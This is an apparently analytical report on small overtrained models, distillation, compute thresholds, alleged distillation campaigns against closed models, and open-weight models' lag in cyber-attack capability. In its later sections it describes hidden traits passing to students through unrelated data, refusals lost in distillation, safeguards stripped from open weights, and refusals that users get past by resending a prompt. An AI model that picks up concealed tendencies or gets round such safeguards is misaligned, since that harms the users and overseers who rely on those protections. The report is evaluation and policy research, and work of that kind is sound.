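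The proposed explanation is that common and rare tasks compete for the same parameters. When a small model trains on a rare example, its parameters shift slightly towards solving the task. Training on a lot of ordinary text then shifts them elsewhere, which undoes the progress before the next rare example arrives. A larger model has enough capacity to learn the common tasks well, after which they cause only weak adjustments and no longer disrupt learning of the rare one. In an experiment that supports this explanation, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in bunches, and the models learned less when the gaps between bunches were longer.

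This is somewhat reassuring about dangerous capabilities, since detailed knowledge of how to attack a particular industrial control system, for example, is rare in ordinary text. But the experiments did not cover heavily overtrained models or very large ones, and Huang and colleagues point out that making a task more common in the data might teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. A developer, or anyone who can fine-tune the weights, could do this for a dangerous task. A small model could then be dangerous in one field but mediocre overall, so a low score on general benchmarks is weak evidence that it is safe.

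Overtrained models can also be harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its training and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more training were always better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on instruction following and about 2% on several standard benchmarks. This is probably because longer training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. When the team added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of several much smaller models, those with more training lost more of their ability.

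The decline did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500, so the larger model may not have been trained long enough to show it.

A developer may be able to avoid much of the harm. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute it less to the amount of data than to the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of pre-training. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the forgetting caused by fine-tuning increased suddenly at the point where the developer began lowering it. Rofin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with smaller adjustments preserved more of a model's general abilities. Their evidence on the cause is correlational,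 and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Treating this fragility as a safeguard would be a mistake, because the models lost mostly general ability, and someone who wants a model for one harmful purpose may not care about that. Fragility could also mislead an evaluator. A fine-tuned model may fail a test because the evaluator damaged it by using too high a learning rate, which a more careful attacker would have avoided.

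### Which open-weight models fall below the EU's threshold

Overtraining matters most for open-weight models, because their users pay for the hardware and so gain the most from a model that is cheap to run. The table compares five well-known open-weight models with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The figures for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that Ruiloba Portilla cites. For the three models from 2026, the table shows how many training tokens each would need to reach the threshold. These token counts are based on the active parameters reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and, for Moonshot's Kimi K3, in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

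| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training compute | Below 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | 21 billion | About 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 117 billion | About 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | Reaches 10²⁵ at 128 trillion tokens | Almost certainly |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | Reaches 10²⁵ at 34 trillion tokens | Close to the line |
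| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.78 trillion | Reaches 10²⁵ at 16 trillion tokens | Probably not |

The conclusions about the 2026 models are inferences. The 36-trillion-token example in the European Commission's guidelines suggests that training on 128 trillion tokens would be extraordinary but training on 34 trillion would not. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used for K3, but Meta was already using 15 trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024. Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data also count towards the EU's total and could put V4-Pro above the threshold.

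None of the five models is likely to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations set by California, New York and Illinois. Kimi K3 would need to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. Yet open-weight models can already do work that a dangerous-capability evaluation should catch. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

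### Testing a small model

A small model needs its own tests, even if its developer has tested a larger one and found nothing alarming. The fairest comparison gives both models the same inference compute rather than the same number of attempts. If an evaluator allows the 77-billion-parameter model 100 attempts at a task, the 8-billion-parameter model should get nearly 1,000. When evaluators fine-tune an open-weight model for a dangerous field, they should try several learning rates before concluding that the model lacks a capability.

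The hardware a model needs largely determines how closely anyone can watch its use, and that hardware depends more on total parameters than on active ones. Kimi K3's weights take up 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, according to 华尔街见闻, and would fill about 70 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who wanted to run it would have to rent those chips from a cloud company, which would have at least a customer record and a chance to notice misuse.

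DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs much less hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running it on a single server with four accelerator cards, with most of its weights compressed to 4 bits. The server produced up to 1,327 tokens per second across 64 simultaneous requests, which is about 115 million tokens a day at that rate. A company or a well-funded criminal group could own such a server and run the model without anyone outside knowing.

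An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on a gaming computer or a good laptop. No cloud company is involved, so nobody can count the attempts. Evaluators should test both the original and the compressed version, because many people will run the compressed one and compression may make an overtrained model less capable. They should also base the number of attempts on what a user's own machine could make in weeks of continuous work, because each additional attempt takes only time and electricity.

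## How distillation works and what it carries over

Distillation improves a small model (the student) using text or feedback from a stronger one (the teacher). It usually takes much less compute than overtraining, which improves a small model by giving it more text. The share of the teacher's ability that the student ends up with varies widely. It was about nine-tenths on competition mathematics in the best-known case, and less than a third on long programming tasks in a recent one.

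### Four ways to learn from a teacher

The oldest method trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. Suppose a training text says "The capital of Australia is Canberra". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "Canberra" came next. In distillation, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 90% for "Canberra" and 6% for "Sydney", and the developer adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student therefore gets more information from each token, including which wrong answers are plausible. The developer needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, which normally means having the teacher's weights, and the two models must use the same token vocabulary.

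Training on written answers requires only the teacher's text. The developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, usually discards the bad answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The teacher gives more likely answers more often, so a large sample roughly reflects its probabilities. However, *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) points out that such a sample often misses much of what the teacher could have written.

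Training on reasoning works the same way, except that the text includes the teacher's intermediate steps. Anyone can collect these from an open-weight teacher. Companies such as OpenAI hide them and return at most a summary, partly to prevent distillation. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) found that a student can still learn a lot from a closed teacher's visible actions and summaries.

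The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, which researchers call on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, use this training signal for each token:

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 50%, the signal is ln 5 ≈ 1.6 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 1%, the signal is about −2.3 and training makes it less likely. Training therefore corrects the student's own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's answers. This method again requires the teacher's probabilities. A cruder version, in which the teacher writes a grade for the whole attempt, needs only the teacher's text.

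Developers often combine these methods. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained to reason, first on text generated by its teacher model and then through on-policy distillation.

### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how well students learn by matching a teacher's probabilities. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. This formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1%:

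L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

- L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's.
- N_S is the student's number of parameters and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on.
- L₀ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens.
- The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

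The last bracket resembles the Chinchilla law in that it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data. It disappears if size and data are unlimited, and the student's loss then equals the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T.

The two middle factors both grow as the teacher improves. The one containing L₀ compares the teacher with what the student could have learned alone. It is close to zero for a much weaker teacher, so the student ends up about as weak as the teacher, and close to one for a much stronger teacher. The constant d₁ sets where the change happens, f₁ how abrupt it is, and c₁ how steep. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term of the formula but raises the second, and beyond some point the student gets worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. They found that the difference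 between the two models' probabilities kept growing as teachers improved, until the student could no longer benefit.

Distillation beats ordinary training when two conditions hold. First, the student's training compute must be below a limit that rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training finds the best model of that size, while an imperfect teacher limits the student. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses. A developer that has to train a teacher for just one student would do better to spend all the compute on the student.

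The law does not cover training on reasoning or on records of an agent's work, but there too a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four models solve the same command-line tasks and trained students on 8,100 records of each model's successful attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.4% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its 32-billion-parameter student scored 15.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%, and its student scored 20.6%.

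The likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3.2 checked files and results more often, so the student could learn from its records how to find out what to do. Claude took about half as many turns and showed less of its reasoning. When Yang and colleagues removed the checking steps from the training signal, the score of DeepSeek's student fell to 13.8%. Ranking students by the strength of their teachers would have put these two in the wrong order.

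### Counting the compute

If the teacher processes or writes each of the student's training tokens once, the total compute is approximately

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The terms are the student's training, the teacher's work for the student, and the teacher's own training on D_T tokens. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters trains on them once:

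Teacher's writing: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

Student's training: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

The total is 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/38 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Under EU law, this total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher had been trained on 20 trillion tokens, including that compute would add 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the total above the threshold.

Teaching an existing model to reason can take far less compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller students, made by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 samples from R1. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 hours of chip time, worth $10,000 at rental prices. DeepSeek trained each student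 on the samples two or three times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per sample. Even if every sample had reached the limit, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student would have taken at most about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, on top of the compute Alibaba had spent on the original model.

### Reasoning and coding

DeepSeek's results show how much that small amount of compute could add. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

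| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher, 37 billion active parameters) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 70-billion-parameter student | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
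| OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many mathematics problems as GPT-4o, a leading closed model of the previous year, but did much worse on science questions, which require more factual knowledge. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model directly with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and the resulting model did worse than the distilled version on every test.

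Much of what the students gained seems to have been a way of working rather than new knowledge. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's answers to just 920 competition problems beat versions of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. Such a small set of examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that in on-policy distillation, problems the teacher had failed in all four attempts were as useful for training as problems it had always solved.

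How far such skills spread depends on whether the teacher and student come from the same base model. When Li and colleagues used a teacher and student with the same base, the student model trained only on short English mathematics problems but came close to the teacher's level on Chinese problems, on several problems chained together, and even on programming. With a teacher from a different base, student models improved mainly on the kind of problem they had trained on. One 7-billion-parameter student barely improved on chained problems, although its teacher was stronger than the same-base teacher. Models that share a base are normally the same size, so the broad transfer matters most when a company merges specialised versions of one model, and less when it compresses a large model into a small one.

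### Long and unfamiliar tasks

Students fall further behind their teachers on agent tasks, which take many steps in a row. Kopiczko and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as a teacher for two Qwen models. They tested them on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday applications for a user, and on SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes bugs in real software. An AppWorld scenario is a group of related tasks, all of which the agent must complete.

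| Model | AppWorld tasks | AppWorld scenarios | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (teacher) | 89.3% | 82.1% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-32B before distillation | 11.5% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-32B after distillation | 59.1% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before distillation | 7.3% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after distillation | 48.2% | 31.0% | 27.8% |

These are large gains, and the AppWorld students learned from only 270 recorded runs. But the students are much less consistent than the teacher. Luna's score drops by less than 10% when it has to complete whole scenarios, while the 32-billion-parameter student's drops by over 40%.

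Part of the gap on SWE-bench may come from the test's limit on text. More than a third of the students' runs reached that limit, compared with about 9% of Luna's. The students might have scored higher with a larger limit, so their scores are better read as a lower bound on what they can do.

A smaller gap between student and teacher doesn't remove the problem. In *SOD* (2026), standard on-policy distillation brought a tool-using student with 1.7 billion parameters to only 58.9% of the performance of its 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student reached 69.8% when training gave less weight to steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable.

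Ordinary benchmarks can also miss weaknesses in how a model handles the unexpected. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) found that students of AM-Thinking-v1 outscored students of R1 and of a large Qwen model on mathematics and programming. But *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) found that AM-Thinking's students were worse at recovering from misleading reasoning than others with similar benchmark scores, a weakness their teacher shared.

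Distillation can remove abilities. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined problems that students had solved before distillation and failed afterwards. Some students reached the right answer, then changed it to a wrong one during an unnecessary check. Given the same partial solution, the teachers kept the right answer 89–95% of the time, so the students had learned to check their answers but not when to stop.

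### Refusals and other safety training

A student model can learn to reason from its teacher without learning when to refuse. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a final stage of R1's training meant to make it more helpful and less harmful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that this stage used 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, and that DeepSeek documented no such training for the students distilled from R1.

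Measurements of the effect are mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that models distilled from R1 were 2.17% less accurate than the original models at identifying risky content, but gave somewhat fewer harmful responses. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%), but in one privacy test they leaked much less (5.1% against 22.4%).

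A safer teacher may not produce a safer student, even when the developer is trying to distil safety. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained students on several teachers' reasoning about whether to refuse. Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its internal state was closer to that of the model it had started from, which suggests that the old behaviour had survived the training.

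These students were also inconsistent. When each harmful prompt was sent eight times, many of the prompts that got an unsafe answer still got a safe one more than half the time. An evaluator who sends each prompt only once could therefore record a refusal that a user would get past by repeating it.

However, developers can transfer safety behaviour deliberately. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a student learned it from a teacher that refused almost everything, but the student did not start refusing harmless requests. This is most useful for a closed student, since users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight one. Losing those safeguards matters more once a student has learned to reason, because better reasoning makes a model's dangerous plans more workable, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

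### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) recounts how they prompted a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard version of the experiment, in which researchers first discard any output with a possible link to the trait, and the student and teacher start from the same base model.

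*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between models that don't share a base model. The effect is therefore a greater concern for a company that trains one version of a model on another's outputs than for an outsider who uses a closed model's answers to train an unrelated one. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* cites two studies in which the transferred trait disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) differed between training and testing.

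Filtering the data is a weak defence because the signal is not in the data's meaning. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced it largely to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *A balloon effect* (2026) reports that removing a visible statistical trace of the trait from a set of numbers did not detectably reduce what the student picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's known trait could miss the change.

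Most of these experiments involve simple preferences, so they do not show that a student could learn a complex skill, such as breaking into a network, from unrelated numbers. The more realistic worry is that the student could pick up a harmful tendency that nobody has noticed in the teacher. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled models usually check whether the student kept the teacher's skills, not whether it also picked up such tendencies.

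### What testing the teacher tells an evaluator

A good evaluation of the teacher shows which dangerous capabilities to look for in the student. If the teacher fails a task despite thorough elicitation, distillation from that teacher alone is unlikely to enable the student to do it. The student may still get the capability from its base model, from another teacher or from later training.

A student can beat its teacher's single-attempt score if it gets more attempts. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of the AIME problems in one attempt, while its teacher, R1, solved 79.8%. When the student wrote 64 answers to each problem and the most common one was taken as final, it solved 83.3%. If its answers were as long as R1's, this took about 12 times as much inference compute as R1's single attempt, but the student runs on hardware that many people own.

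When the teacher does have a dangerous capability, its score is a poor guide to how much of that capability the student has. The student needs its own test, with long tasks and a budget large enough to finish them. Li and colleagues recommend testing for safety in every field, even if the training prompts came from only one. The evaluator should also test the student's base model, since comparing the two shows what distillation added. If the teacher shares that base model, that is a reason to look for hidden traits too.

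## Copying closed models through their interfaces, and how far open models trail

Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after about three to ten months, depending on who measures the lag and how. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so when a developer releases a closed model with a dangerous capability, an unprotected equivalent will probably follow within a year. It is less clear that the closed release causes this. Keeping the closed model off the market would slow other companies down if they catch up by training on its outputs, but would make little difference if they catch up mostly through their own research.

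### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models in violation of its terms of service. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
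| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, rewriting politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use and orchestration |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

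In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies accused. They accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to train its open-weight model Kimi K3.

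The basic accusation is credible. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee about similar conduct by DeepSeek employees, and that Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities. Some Chinese models also introduce themselves as Claude, as one would expect of models trained on Claude's text.

However, all of these accusers have an interest in making these claims. The AI companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic uses its disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it already supported. Anthropic published totals and descriptions rather than records that outsiders could check. The number of exchanges doesn't show how many of them a company used in training, or how much its models improved as a result.

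The advisory also has a problem with dates. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". But R1 first appeared in January 2025, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) notes. The agencies may have meant later versions with the same names, such as R1-0528 and V3.1, which CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested. Even so, the advisory dates the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before anyone outside OpenAI could have bought answers from GPT-5. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published that model for anyone to download. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details of which models were used to train which, though they don't refute the accusation.

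China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in July, before the advisory appeared. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) calls them a double standard without "any actual evidence". It points to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and adds that many American companies distil Chinese models. The short interval is a weak defence if MiniMax could switch to a new teacher within a day. The point about American companies is stronger as a charge of hypocrisy than as a denial. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor based one of its top products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had published that model's weights.

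### How much of the progress distillation explains

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of how much effort the companies made than of how much distillation helped them.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert tries to estimate the effect of this copying from Anthropic's figures. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. Lambert's own team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune the open model Olmo 3. He concludes that the two companies had enough data to meaningfully improve their models' post-training, but does not consider it a crucial factor. He expects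 DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect.

The judgement on DeepSeek depends on what its models still lacked. Even a small dataset can help a model a lot if it has the relevant knowledge but hasn't learned a method for using it. By February 2026, though, DeepSeek had been building its own reasoning models for over a year, so it had less to gain from such a dataset.

Lambert's main argument is that in reinforcement learning, a teacher's answers cannot replace the model's own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. In *How distillation is used today*, written after K3's release, he describes distillation as a way to start post-training, followed by a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. He says it is most useful when a company enters a field where its models are weak. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the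 best teacher, as Yang and colleagues found for command-line work.

Lambert and the US agencies disagree about Fable 5's role in Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence, while the agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Both could be partly right, since a company can add a new teacher model's answers late in post-training without gaining much from them. Settling the question would require Moonshot's training records.

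*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to Lambert's. It describes frontier models' outputs as an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but says that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not do massive damage. An essay on the blog Interconnected predicts that the loss would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than large technology firms with plenty of their own data. It also says that delaying or restricting the release of the strongest American models is unlikely to change much.

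This is informed opinion, and nobody has trained the same model at this scale with and without a closed teacher's data. Still, the argument from reinforcement learning is good and suggests that withholding a closed model would delay open-weight competitors by less than the full lag. The delay would probably be longest for skills that are new to those competitors.

### Measurements of the lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most useful measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in dangerous capabilities. It matches an open-weight model to the closed model with the closest results, then counts the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

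The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI allowed five attempts at each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

The upper figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones, one such range, represents a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. The model starts with access to the network and must work through 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and recorded how many steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months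 older.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. The 4-to-7-month range therefore describes the best open-weight model on each kind of test, and a strong open-weight model can be further behind.

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. Nobody is defending the network, setting off an alert carries no penalty, and the designers made sure there is a route through it. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also compared models at equal numbers of tokens, even though their prices differ. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repeated runs would not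 help if V4-Pro always got stuck at the same step.

Estimates of the lag on general ability vary more, partly because they rely on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, originally estimated an average lag of three months, and now puts it at four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates nine public benchmarks from eight whose questions are private, and finds a longer lag on the private ones.

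| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges, best open-weight model | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

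Results on public and private benchmarks probably differ partly because developers can prepare for the public ones. Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Private tests are the better guide to dangerous capabilities.

A lag in months also describes only capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has recorded, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how long open-weight models will take to match the later models. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool without safeguards.

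### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own services on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model in between. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models.

They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model tries to turn each vulnerability into a working attack and earns credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. In the table, the leaders' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's result on code execution come from The Decoder's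 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. The two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

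The single success matters more than the average of 17 steps. If K3 succeeds in 10% of runs and the runs are independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs and an 88% chance in twenty. But one success in ten runs is weak evidence for that 10% rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, and more runs would have narrowed that range at little expense.

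The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own hardware and got similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it, and closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026. K3 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest set, which require models to find new vulnerabilities in real software.

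Moonshot later published K3's weights, TechInformed reports. The joint test was well timed because it came before the release, the one step that nobody can reverse, but neither institute could make the release depend on the result.

### Why K3 was weaker at hacking

K3's results on general benchmarks were much closer to the frontier. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own comparisons, K3 generally scored above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but below Fable 5.

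The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the contrast. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about hacking, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very few working attacks. A student model trained on it would become good at programming without becoming equally good at hacking. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards not only stop customers from misusing the model directly but also keep the most dangerous skills out of any copies.

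An earlier Moonshot model showed the same pattern. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40.0% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, also trailed GPT-5 by far more on Cybench, where it scored 49.5%, than on mathematics, where it scored 82.3%, even though OpenAI did not have to get past its own safeguards to train it. Part of the pattern may be that strong models all score near the top of a mathematics test, while their scores on hacking tests still differ.

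Timing could also explain much of K3's deficit. The closed models behind April's jump were only three months old in July. A company trailing by the usual four to seven months would not have been expected to match them yet, whatever it had trained on.

Irregular attributes the gap to reliability more than knowledge. In its tests, K3 had knowledge of the relevant techniques but was worse than the best closed models at carrying out a long attack and recovering from setbacks. Distilled students have the same weakness on harmless software tasks, where no safeguard filters the teacher's answers.

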